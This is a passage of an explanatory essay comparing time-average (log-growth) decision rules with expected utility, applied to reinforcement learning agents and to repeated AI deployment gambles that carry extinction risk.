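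The rule also cannot rank two options that both risk ruin, because a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin and a 50% chance both give a value of minus infinity. To prefer the first, the planner needs another principle, such as minimising the probability of ruin before considering growth.

Peters and Gell-Mann see the infinite penalty as a strength and use it in a dispute over the St Petersburg paradox. The paradox involves a lottery in which somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payout starts at $1 and doubles with every tail, so its expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. Under the log-growth rule, a person with $500 would pay at most about $5.50. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger objected that faster-growing payouts would make the expected logarithm infinite too, and concluded that utility must have an upper bound. Peters and Gell-Mann reply that even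 with those payouts, a gambler who used the logarithm would never pay a price that could bankrupt him. Like Menger, Jones prefers utility with an upper bound, but the reply doesn't apply to his model, where the utility of death is finite.

Whether an expected logarithm of minus infinity describes a typical path depends on how often the risk recurs. A constant risk in every round makes ruin certain eventually, so the time average and the expected logarithm are both minus infinity. If the risk occurs only in the first round, nearly all paths grow normally forever, but the expected logarithm is still minus infinity. In that case even log growth is not ergodic, and no single time average describes all paths. This matters for AI because developers might take a dangerous step once or many times. Peters and Gell-Mann say they did not develop their methods for one-shot gambles, such as a bet after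 which the gambler is certain to die.

### Training software on the wrong average

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, a method of training software agents by trial and error. An agent chooses actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its choices to increase the expected total reward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, apply this method to the coin toss. Their agent starts with 100 points and decides what fraction α of its points to stake on each toss. Its expected total after T rounds is

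100 × (1 + 0.05α)^T

so the choice that maximises expected reward is to stake everything. In a simulation of that policy, all ten randomly selected agents ended with almost nothing.

Agents that learned from experience did somewhat better. With PPO, a standard training algorithm, they avoided the worst policy but still lost points over time. Averaging the reward over a long period doesn't solve the problem if the algorithm takes the expected value first, because staking everything would still look best.

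Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. In the first, researchers estimate from data how the size of reward fluctuations depends on the total so far, then train the agent on changes in a transformed total. This is a practical version of Peters and Adamou's formula. In the second, they add the growth rate along individual paths to the training objective. In the third, the agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its training includes the effects of compounding. The first two produced winning policies in the coin toss, and the third improved on standard training. So far researchers have applied these remedies only to simple environments, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

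Baumann and colleagues also give an example with an absorbing state. A delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys it, or a longer route with no risk. The short route earns an average of about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the short route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

Unlike the coin toss, this example doesn't require a time average. A destroyed robot earns nothing more, so the expected number of points from n trips by the short route is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). For 23 or more trips, that is less than the 80n points from the safe route. Comparing single trips is a mistake because it leaves out the later deliveries that the robot's destruction would prevent.

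## Does the time-average argument replace expected utility?

Maximising long-run growth and maximising expected utility lead to the same choices when utility is logarithmic and wealth compounds. The two can conflict under other attitudes to risk, and supporters of the time-average view say expected utility is then the wrong guide. Critics have mostly succeeded in showing that time averages can't replace expected utility as a general theory of choice. Their objections have been less effective against the narrower claim that people take fewer risks when gains and losses compound.

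### Ending up richer is not the same as choosing well

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the log-growth rule for decades. He accepted that a gambler who follows it will almost surely overtake one who consistently follows a different one, but he denied that this makes it the best rule for someone whose utility isn't logarithmic, however long the game lasts.

The coin toss from the previous section, which adds 50% to the money staked or removes 40% of it, shows why. The table gives the results of 100 rounds for a gambler who starts with $1. The last column shows the certain sum that would be worth as much as playing the game to a person with a curvature of 2, whose utility is −1/W at wealth W.

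| Share of wealth staked each round | Median wealth | Expected wealth | Equivalent certain sum at a curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | $1.59 | $1.86 | $1.36 |
| 25% | $1.86 | $3.46 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $11.81 | $0.08 |
| 100% | $0.005 | $131.50 | Almost nothing |

The log-growth rule selects the 25% stake, which has the highest median. A gambler who cares only about expected wealth stakes everything, and the person with a curvature of 2 does best by staking about 12.5%.

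For this last person, playing by the log-growth rule is worth exactly as much as not playing. Her utility depends on 1/W, and a round with a 25% stake leaves the expected value of 1/W unchanged:

½ × 1/1.125 + ½ × 1/0.9 = 1

Playing more rounds doesn't help, because each round multiplies the expected value by 1. After 10,000 rounds, there is a 99.7% probability that a 25% stake leaves her richer than a 12.5% stake would, but by her own standards the 25% stake is still no better than not playing. Unlucky paths become rarer as the game goes on, but they also leave her poorer, and for her the two effects cancel out.

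Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes that maximising expected log wealth maximises only logarithmic utility, and that no utility function can serve people who have a different one. He also agrees that a long run of good bets can end badly. In a simulation he reports, an investor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the money staked. Under the log-growth rule, median final wealth was $17,269, and in 166 of 1,000 trials the investor made more than 100 times the original sum. In the worst trial, the investor lost 98% of the original $1,000.

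Staking half as much reduced the median to $8,043, but the investor finished ahead in 954 trials instead of 870. Samuelson suggested to Ziemba that half-sized stakes, or the utility function −1/W, fit the evidence better. Ziemba agrees that half stakes add a lot of security, but he still considers the full rule valuable for investors who can tolerate violent swings.

Robert Merton and Samuelson raised the more technical objection that a criterion defined by what happens as time goes to infinity isn't an expected utility. Ziemba answers with work by David Luenberger, who starts from preferences over infinite sequences of wealth instead of wealth at a final date. Some investors with such preferences maximise expected log wealth, while others trade it off against the variance of log wealth. This gives the log-growth rule a consistent foundation, but only for people who care only about the infinite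 tail of the sequence. Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba also cites in support, thought it reasonable to say that the growth-optimal portfolio "does better" in the long run, but added that this doesn't mean that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should choose it.

### Does expected utility need ergodicity?

Ziemba defends the log-growth rule as one approach among several. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, claims more broadly that expected utility theory and its descendants rest on "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, reply that the theory makes no assumption about processes over time. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it applies equally to a choice one person makes once. Its standard justifications, by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,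 and Leonard Savage, don't involve averages over time or groups of people.

Peters suggests that people may differ less than their circumstances do. Doctor and colleagues also object to the idea that everyone should have the same attitude to risk, citing thousands of studies that found differences between individuals, including one with 2,939 subjects in 30 countries. They add that people care about consumption throughout their lives, for example while raising children, and not only about how fast their wealth grows.

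In their thought experiment, a person with $10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, with certainty. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it multiplies wealth by 10^(−200,000), which leaves practically nothing.

Process A leaves the person with a thousandth of a cent. Process B leaves $10 million with a probability of 99.97%. Measured in powers of ten per round, however, expected log growth is

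A: −3

B: 0.0001 × (−200,000) + 0.9999 × 1 ≈ −19

The log-growth rule therefore selects A, which almost nobody would choose.

The example is a strong objection to applying the rule to a short series. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the long run, because process B does fall behind A on almost every path if the rounds continue. But the chance that B has suffered at least one disaster reaches 50% only after about 6,900 rounds, and until then B is probably ahead. A planner therefore needs to know how many rounds remain, which the long-run growth rate doesn't show, before deciding whether that rate is relevant.

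Peters (2020) answered the critics in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, and Peters and Adamou set out the programme's current position in their 2026 revision. They argue that an expected value averages over imagined worlds, only one of which will exist, so the decision-maker usually can't receive it.

Doctor and colleagues think Peters and Adamou misunderstand what an average is for when they require that somebody be able to realise it. Somebody who insures a house takes account of a fire that will probably never happen, and averaging over a burnt house and an intact one helps them decide whether to insure, even though nobody experiences that average. The requirement is an extra philosophical premise, and a reader who doesn't already accept it has little reason to give up expected utility.

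The two sides also disagree about which principle of rational choice a supporter of time averages must reject. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, tries to make the difference precise by deriving the conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising time-average growth. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* argues that people can give up independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's principles, without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. Independence requires that a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B still prefer it when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.

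A supporter of time averages may not need to go so far. As long as gains and losses compound, the log-growth rule is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility, which satisfies independence. The conflict seems to arise when the growth process changes. Suppose a gambler with $100 can toss a coin for a gain of $50 or a loss of $40. On the time-average view, the gambler should accept if later rounds involve the same sums of money, and refuse if they involve the same percentages. A person with one fixed utility function over final wealth could also accept one series of tosses and refuse the other, because the two series lead to different distributions of final wealth. The choice looks like a change of utility function when the first toss, which has the same results in both cases, is considered alone.

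### What does the theory predict?

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the programme has produced few claims that evidence could refute. He begins with a problem on which it does make a prediction. An investor divides wealth between shares, which have an expected return of μ and a volatility of σ, and a safe asset that pays r. The two theories recommend these shares of wealth in the risky asset:

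Maximum growth: θ = (μ − r) / σ²

Expected utility: θ = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, the growth rule implies that every investor should hold 125% of their wealth in shares, borrowing the extra 25%. Expected utility gives the same answer when the curvature of the utility function is 1, but 62.5% when it is 2 and about 31% when it is 4.

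The growth rule is easier to refute than expected utility in this problem because it predicts a specific value of θ. As Toda notes, expected utility predicts only that θ will be proportional to (μ − r)/σ², since researchers can't observe γ directly. The growth rule doesn't describe investors well. Ziemba reports that the investment industry makes little use of the log-growth strategy, partly because it requires such large and concentrated bets.

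Toda then asks about a person who lives for three periods, earns an income, and decides in each period how much to consume and how to invest the rest. Economists can solve this problem once they specify a utility function. Toda finds no solution from supporters of time averages, although Peters had published the portfolio result 12 years earlier. This gap is more serious than the charge of pseudoscience, because maximising the growth of wealth gives no reason to consume anything before the final period. The theory therefore needs to explain what wealth is for. Models of AI and extinction, which measure welfare by consumption and years of life, need the same explanation.

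Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology, which Peters wants to exclude. Eleven supporters of the programme (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) responded in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”*. They write that Ford and Kay wrongly believe the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and that uncertainty is large where the model operates.

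The coin toss shows how each side could have a point. If the gambler stakes everything each round, the standard deviation of the average growth rate is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.46 points after 10,000, so uncertainty about growth shrinks toward zero. But uncertainty about wealth increases. After 100 rounds, one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides final wealth by nearly 100. The future is almost certain under a theory based only on the growth rate, but the gambler has to live on the final wealth, which is still very uncertain.

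Hulme and colleagues also say that laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions that differ from those of expected utility theory. Ford and Kay (2024) reply in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that the group misinterpreted their earlier paper and left its main criticism unanswered.

### An experiment with sums and percentages

In *Ergodicity breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) gave the same people additive and multiplicative gambles to test the prediction that apparent utility functions depend on how wealth grows. Oliver Hulme, first author of the reply to Ford and Kay, was one of the researchers.

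Doctor and colleagues describe the design in an early version of the study. At the start of each treatment, participants received about $150 in Danish kroner. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each with two equally likely results. In one treatment the results added or removed fixed sums, and in the other they multiplied the total so far. At the end, the experimenters randomly selected ten rounds from each treatment and played out the gambles the participant had chosen to determine the payment.

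Participants avoided risk more when the gambles were multiplicative. Their estimated utility functions were close to those that would maximise the time-average growth of their money in the game. Meder and colleagues conclude that existing theories of decision-making don't explain the change.

Doctor and colleagues offer several other explanations. Participants received only the final payment, so an analyst should apply expected utility to that payment. The experimenters instead applied it to each round separately, as if people had received and spent the intermediate totals. Participants also couldn't know which gambles were coming, and repeated multiplication is harder to calculate than repeated addition. People tend to dislike gambles with unclear probabilities and complicated calculations, which could make them more cautious in the multiplicative treatment even if their utility function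 never changed. The experimenters also replaced sequences that would have led to a payment below zero or above about $560, so neither process was purely additive or multiplicative.

Another criticism concerns prospect theory, a psychological model in which people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Doctor and colleagues say that the researchers left this weighting out of their version of the theory, and that the omission matters even when every probability is one half. Suppose someone with linear utility gives the better result of a fifty-fifty gamble a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5. A gamble between 90 and 10 is then worth 46 to them, and a gamble between 60 and 40 is worth 49, so they choose the safer gamble even though their utility has no curvature.

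These objections weaken the inference from the experiment to a theory of rational choice, but they don't overturn the result. People became more cautious, which is the direction of change that Peters's theory predicts. This also counts against the claim that the theory can't be tested. Doctor and colleagues themselves suggest that proponents of the two approaches should collaborate on such data. But even a perfect experiment of this kind would only describe what people do with modest sums of money, and couldn't show that a government ought to maximise long-run growth when extinction is possible.

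### Does the argument carry over to humanity?

Humanity seems a natural case for the time-average view, because there is only one human history and nobody can pool resources with people in other possible worlds. But the view also depends on a long series of rounds. Under Peters and Adamou's criterion, a person should choose the process that will almost certainly have produced more wealth after enough time.

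Suppose one policy leaves humanity with an extinction risk of 1% a year and another reduces it to 0.1%. Humanity would last about 100 years on average under the first policy and 1,000 under the second, so a planner who averages over the possible dates of extinction prefers the second. The time-average criterion ranks neither policy above the other, because after enough time both almost certainly lead to a world with no people and no wealth.

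A one-time risk raises a different problem for the time-average argument. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction immediately and otherwise makes the economy grow by 10% a year forever, compared with 2% without it. However long anyone waits, the chance that the technology has left humanity richer never rises above 90%. Peters and Adamou exclude such cases by requiring every path to have the same long-run growth rate, whereas here 90% of paths grow at 10% a year and the rest end in extinction. To decide, the planner has to weigh the two groups against each other, which means averaging over possible outcomes after all.

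Participants on the Effective Altruism Forum have debated whether time averages could nevertheless improve decisions about the distant future. They discussed a button with a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending it. Maximising expected happiness means pressing the button every time, although repeated presses almost guarantee ruin. The proposed solution was to use expected values for single or additive decisions and time averages for repeated multiplicative ones.

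Ford, who had already published his criticism with Kay, replied that this distinction doesn't determine what to do. Anyone can describe a finite series of gambles as a single gamble. Two rounds of the coin toss, for example, amount to a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. The proposal would treat the two descriptions differently, although they lead to the same final wealth with the same probabilities.

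He also thought ruin was too loosely defined. A gambler who brings a limited amount of cash to a casino may run out and have to stop, but that is no reason to abandon ordinary analysis of the bets. If any possibility of ruin required special treatment, the chance of an asteroid strike would affect every decision. People would then have to either devote everything to preventing it or accept that they had no method for making decisions.

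Other participants pointed out that the paradox is a problem for linear utility, not for expected utility in general. If utility is the square root of happiness and happiness today is 1, pressing the button gives an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72. Not pressing it gives 1, so the planner refuses. A defender of the proposal answered that people may not want diminishing returns in this case, because diminishing returns would imply that saving another life matters less when many people are already safe. The time-average view seemed to justify caution without that implication.

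This is a real motive for the proposal, but the multiplicative preferences of Bommier and colleagues also satisfy it. They give every year of welfare equal weight when the future is certain, and they add an aversion to gambling with the total. A planner with these preferences refuses to press the button whenever εX is greater than about 0.04, where X is the total welfare of history without the button and ε is the temporal risk aversion parameter. The planner still uses expected utility, and can refuse the first press without knowing whether anyone will offer a second.

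### Caution without time averages

A planner with no aversion to risk can still have good reason to be careful near ruin. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies a software agent that values every point equally and maximises the expected sum of future points, with each step's points counting 5% less than the previous step's. If the agent's stock of points falls to zero, it stays ruined for ever and receives a penalty of 100 points.

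In the main example, a safe action adds 1 point. A risky one adds 24 points with a probability of 65% and removes 30 with a probability of 35%, which is an average gain of 5.1. An agent that looked only one step ahead would always take the risk. The best policy is to play safe while the stock is 30 or less, where a single loss means ruin, and to take the risk above that level. Far from ruin, the agent's future is worth almost

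5.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 102 points

A loss near the boundary destroys continuation value, meaning the gains the agent could expect from later steps, as well as the points lost. Each safe step may earn few points, but it brings the agent closer to the level at which it can survive losing a gamble.

The threat of ruin affects the value of gains and losses even when one bad result can't cause it. Suppose a win and a loss are the same size and p is the probability of winning. Far from the boundary, a loss lowers the value of the future 1/z times as much as a win raises it, where z is between 0 and 1 and satisfies

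0.95 × (p × z + (1 − p) / z) = 1

When p is 65%, the ratio is 2.14. Psychologists often estimate that people feel losses about 2.25 times as strongly as gains, but Chen doesn't claim to have explained human behaviour. An agent that learned by trial and error, without being told the rules, showed the same pattern of caution.

The best policy reverses when every option loses points on average. In another example, the safe action removes 16 points a step, while the risky one adds 30 with a probability of 40% and removes 50 otherwise, an average loss of 18. The agent plays safe at some distance from ruin but gambles when it has 16 points or fewer, because the safe action would then ruin it immediately. Ruin is inevitable either way, but a win delays the penalty. Chen found that the agent also gambled when closest to ruin in all 69 declining environments he tested.

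A planner who thinks humanity will almost certainly go extinct soon could therefore have a reason to gamble on a dangerous technology, while a planner in a safe and growing world would have a reason to wait. The log-growth rule can't distinguish between these cases because it rates every risk of extinction at minus infinity.

Chen's model has only two actions, known probabilities, and wins that add a fixed number of points. The fixed gains matter for the button that might double the world's happiness. If a win doubled the value of the entire future and a loss destroyed it, a risk-neutral planner would calculate an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the future's current value and press the button. The risk of losing the future is enough to make such a planner cautious when gains are additive, but when a gain multiplies the value of the future, refusing the gamble can also require some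 risk aversion.

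## What happens when the same gamble with AI is taken repeatedly?

Planners who would all accept a small risk of extinction once may disagree about whether to take it five times, a hundred times or without limit. Their answers depend on how each values ruin and whether that value rises as people become richer.

### One gamble under five rules

The numbers in this illustration are invented. In each round, society deploys a more powerful AI system that multiplies everyone's consumption by 1.5 but has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The risks are independent, and society can stop after any round. Today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6, as in Jones's model, and the utility of death is zero. The rounds take no time, and survivors live at the level of consumption they have reached.

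Under logarithmic utility, a successful round raises utility by ln 1.5, or 0.405. A planner who subtracts ruin as a fixed loss of 6 therefore calculates

0.405 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.105

The answer is the same in every round, so this planner never stops. A planner who maximises expected consumption doesn't stop either, because each round multiplies expected consumption by 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425.

Expected logarithmic utility after n rounds is

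0.95ⁿ × (6 + 0.405n)

which rises from 6 to 6.21 after five rounds and then falls. With a curvature of 2, expected utility is

0.95ⁿ × (7 − 1/1.5ⁿ)

which is 6.02 after one round and 5.92 after two, so the planner stops after the first. A planner who follows the log-growth rule never starts, because any chance of zero consumption makes the expected logarithm minus infinity.

| Rule | Highest acceptable risk for a single round | Rounds taken at 5% risk | Consumption if humanity survives | Total chance of extinction |
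|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed loss of 6, logarithmic utility | 6.8% | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| Maximise expected consumption | 33% | No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| Maximise expected utility, γ = 1 | 6.3% | 5 | 7.6 | 23% |
| Maximise expected utility, γ = 2 | 5.3% | 1 | 1.5 | 5% |
| Log-growth rule | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

For a single round, the fixed-loss planner and the two expected-utility planners have similar limits, between 5.3% and 6.8%. Over a long series, one of them takes a 5% risk of extinction, another takes 23%, and the third keeps gambling until everybody is dead. Comparing the planners on one decision could therefore hide how much the choice of rule matters.

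The planner with logarithmic utility takes a large risk for a small benefit. Five rounds raise expected utility by only 3.5%, and even after ten rounds, with a 40% chance of extinction, expected utility is still slightly above its starting level. The best number of rounds is therefore very sensitive to the estimate of risk. If the true risk were 6% a round, the planner should stop after one round, and if it were 7%, the planner should not start.

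### Smaller risks, taken more often

Making each round safer does not necessarily make the whole series safer, because a planner may respond by taking more rounds. The table repeats the calculation with lower risks.

| Risk per round | Rounds taken, γ = 1 | Total risk, γ = 1 | Rounds taken, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 23% | 1 | 5% |
| 1% | 85 | 57% | 4 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 985 | 63% | 10 | 1.0% |

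Under logarithmic utility, every success adds the same amount of utility, so a fall in the risk per round justifies many more rounds. With a curvature of 2, each success soon adds very little utility, so the planner stops early. Jones's stopping rule has the same property. With logarithmic utility, it implies a total hazard of 1 − 6δ/g, where δ is the annual hazard and g is the growth rate, so the chance of extinction rises towards 63% as the technology becomes safer and δ approaches zero.

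The longest series are unrealistic, since 85 successful rounds would multiply consumption by almost a quadrillion. But even at modest growth, a planner with logarithmic utility may offset much of an improvement in safety by running the technology for longer.

### Updating the value of what ruin destroys

The fixed-loss planner's mistake isn't subtraction. The table compares that planner's running total with expected utility and expected consumption.

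| Rounds | Chance of survival | Fixed-loss total | Expected utility, γ = 1 | Expected consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6.11 | 6.09 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 77% | 6.53 | 6.21 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 36% | 8.11 | 5.06 | 1,192 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 16.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 quadrillion |

At round 100, the fixed-loss planner still counts the gain in full, although there is almost no chance that anybody is alive to enjoy it. The planner also counts every loss in full, and by then the losses add up to 30, five times the value of the world that ruin could destroy. Weighting each round's gain and loss by the chance of reaching that round would correct the total, but the planner would keep gambling, because both would shrink by the same factor and the gain would still be larger.

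The planner fails to stop because the loss stays at 6 while life improves. After five successes, utility is 8.03, and a sixth would raise it to 8.43. Ruin in a given round destroys the life that survivors would otherwise have had, so the calculation for the last two of these rounds should be

Fifth round: 0.4055 − 0.05 × 8.03 = 0.004

Sixth round: 0.4055 − 0.05 × 8.43 = −0.016

A planner who updates the loss this way stops after five rounds, like one who multiplies utility by the probability of survival. Strictly, the loss should be the full continuation value, which includes the chance to gain from later rounds. After one success, the continuation value is 6.54 and the utility is 6.41, but using the continuation value does not change when the planner stops.

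With a fixed loss and logarithmic utility, the gain from success and the expected loss are the same in every round, so the planner either refuses the first round or continues for ever. The planner refuses if the loss is above about 8.1. With a curvature of 2, a fixed loss of 6 happens to give the correct answer, which is to stop after one round. The gain from success falls from 0.33 in the first round to 0.22 in the second, while the expected loss stays at 0.30.

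A government that applied a standard value of life to successive AI decisions could make the same error. Today's value might be reasonable for the first decision, but reusing it after AI had made people several times richer would understate what the next gamble put at risk.

### Double or nothing

Maximising expected consumption does not make a planner cautious, even though growth and survival both compound in the calculation. The planner in the illustration would accept a risk of up to 33% in every round. At a risk just below that limit, humanity would have about a one-in-3,300 chance of surviving 20 rounds.

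The economist Tyler Cowen put a purer version of this problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce. He felt strongly that such a person should be neutral towards risk to that total. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing. The happiness button discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same odds.

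As with the button, the expected number of Earths grows by 2% a round. After ten rounds, there is about a one-in-840 chance that 1,024 Earths exist, and otherwise there are none. The expected number doubles after 35 rounds, by which time the chance of survival is about one in 17 billion.

Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical with caveats. He assumed the two Earths were in universes that didn't interact, because people might eventually have colonised the second one anyway. This assumption matters because, at these odds, the second Earth must add at least 96% of the value of the first for the bet to break even. He also asked how anyone could know that the odds were as described. An error of just over one percentage point would make the bet unfavourable.

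Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", as in the St Petersburg paradox. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". For any fixed number of rounds, a tiny chance of an enormous future can indeed outweigh near-certain ruin in expected value. His reply fails if play never ends, because the probability of ruin is then 100% and there is no chance of an enormous future left to outweigh it.

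Maximising expected value therefore gives no best plan for this game. Stopping after 11 rounds is better than stopping after ten, stopping after 12 is better still, and so on, but never stopping is worse than not playing at all. The planner in the illustration who maximises expected consumption has the same problem, because each decision to continue looks correct but always continuing destroys everything. Bankman-Fried said later in the conversation that expected values work well when all the numbers are finite and become hard to interpret when they are not. He didn't connect this with Cowen's game, though an endless series of bets is one case where the difficulty arises.

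*Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) includes the same bet alongside a remark by Judge Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Kaplan called him a man "willing to flip a coin" on the continued existence of life on Earth. The remark concerns Bankman-Fried's character and doesn't settle whether the rule is wrong, but it shows how far the rule is from ordinary ideas of responsible behaviour.

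Curvature in the utility of consumption does not solve Cowen's problem, because the gamble offers more people rather than richer ones. It also does not restrain Jones's undiscounted planner, who would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to double lifespans. Five successive doublings, each with a 49% risk, would raise lifespans from 100 to 3,200 years but leave humanity only a 3.5% chance of surviving. The expected lifespan would still rise from 100 to 110 years, so the planner would accept the whole series whatever the curvature.

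### Changing Jones's model for repeated decisions

In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tries to make the planner more cautious about population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, but the modified model lets AI change the whole population growth rate n, since a technology powerful enough to double lifespans could presumably affect births too.

If AI brings unlimited consumption, utility per person reaches its ceiling ū, and the value of the future is proportional to ū / (ρ − n), where ρ is the discount rate and n is the population growth rate. The lowest acceptable chance of survival is therefore proportional to ρ − n. As n approaches ρ, this minimum falls to zero and the planner will accept almost certain extinction. According to harsimony, using this criterion might be fine for a single decision with large enough benefits, but using it repeatedly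 "ensures ruin".

The proposed remedy is to value the logarithm of the population instead of the population itself, by analogy with the Kelly criterion. A further version uses a function with more curvature. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the post reports these highest acceptable risks:

| Version of the model | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| Population growth affected by AI | 52% |
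| Logarithm of population | 36% |
| More curvature in population | 8% |

A planner who values the logarithm of population eventually stops gambling. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of causing extinction and otherwise doubles the population. Each doubling adds the same amount of value, but the loss from extinction grows, so the expected loss eventually exceeds the expected gain. A planner who values population in proportion to its size never stops, because each round multiplies the expected population by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9.

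However, the stopping point depends on the unit of population. The post sets extinction at zero and measures population in multiples of its starting size, so a world that stayed at its present size for ever would be worth ln 1, or zero, the same as an extinct one. On this scale, the planner would take 19 doublings, which together carry a 62% chance of extinction. If the planner counted individual people instead, today's population of about 8 billion would be worth ln 8 billion, or 22.8, and the planner would refuse the first doubling.

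harsimony justifies the choice of unit by noting that adding a constant to a utility function doesn't matter. That is true only if the constant also applies to extinction. The log-growth rule avoids the problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but this model replaces that penalty with a zero and so loses the protection against ruin that made the Kelly criterion attractive.

The printed formula for the logarithmic version gives a cutoff above 50% for these growth rates, not the reported 36%, when population is measured in multiples of today's. The 8% figure matches what the model gives when it starts from today's actual population, where the required chance of survival stays at 92% however fast the population grows. The fall from 36% to 8% may therefore reflect a change of units as well as greater aversion to risk.

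The post does not model what would happen to a society that used such cutoffs at several turning points, though it raises the question. The five-rule illustration suggests an answer for gains in consumption. With a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk for one more round is 5.3% today, 3.4% after one success and 2.2% after two. A society that recalculated the cutoff after each success would take one 5% gamble and stop, while one that kept the cutoff at 5.3% would take every 5% gamble it met and have a 64% chance of extinction after 20 of them.

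### Is every repeated risk of ruin unacceptable?

A planner who follows the log-growth rule avoids all these problems by refusing the first round. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a similar refusal when an action could destroy humanity or the global environment. They write about genetically modified crops and nuclear power rather than AI. They argue that anyone who proposes an action suspected of carrying such a risk must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

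They argue that a person who survives a small risk of ruin, and keeps accepting it for the same reason, will eventually be ruined. For example, a one-in-10,000 risk gives a 1% chance of ruin after 100 exposures and a 63% chance after 10,000. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

The calculation is correct for an endless series of independent risks that stay the same size. It is a good argument against the fixed-loss planner and the planner who maximises expected consumption, since both have as much reason to accept each new round as they had to accept the first. But the expected-utility planners stop after one or five rounds, because success weakens the reason to continue. The danger of accepting every gamble therefore doesn't show that accepting a single gamble is wrong, unless society would be unable to stop.

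Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on repeating the gamble. They measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and its expected harm is infinite at any positive probability. They regard gains as necessarily finite, so no gain can compensate. They also reject the idea that total destruction is ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of the system, which is how Jones's planner would compare the two.

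The argument treats gains and losses differently without enough justification. A technology that made every future year better would also have permanent effects, so its benefits could be infinite by the same method. If the future has a finite expected value, because of discounting or a constant risk from other causes, then the loss from ruin is finite too. In Jones's first model, for example, the loss from extinction is u/ρ per person.

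Such a strict rule would still allow most everyday decisions, because it covers only harm that could spread globally. The usual objection is that it would forbid almost everything, since nothing is perfectly safe. Taleb and colleagues call this the paralysis fallacy. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the accident doesn't spread to everyone else, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis applies. Taleb and colleagues also exempt small-scale nuclear power, because the damage would stay local, but not genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably. Whether they are right about crops doesn't affect the exemption for everyday decisions.

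Taleb and colleagues treat some extremely small chances of global harm as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over billions of years. They describe an increase in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ as not very worrying. That is sensible, but it conflicts with their argument that any positive probability of an infinite loss is unacceptable. They are using a threshold below which risks don't count, and they can't derive it from the mathematics of infinite harm.

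Refusing a technology may also carry a risk of ruin. Suppose an AI system had a 5% chance of causing extinction but would prevent a separate 10% chance of extinction from disease. The log-growth rule can't rank the two choices, but a planner who minimised the chance of ruin would use the system. Taleb and colleagues are wary of this kind of argument because a new intervention can create systemic dangers that nobody foresaw. That possibility is a reason to doubt the 5% estimate. They would rather remove the source of a threat than add a technology to counter it, but this doesn't help if the threat is natural and nobody can remove it.

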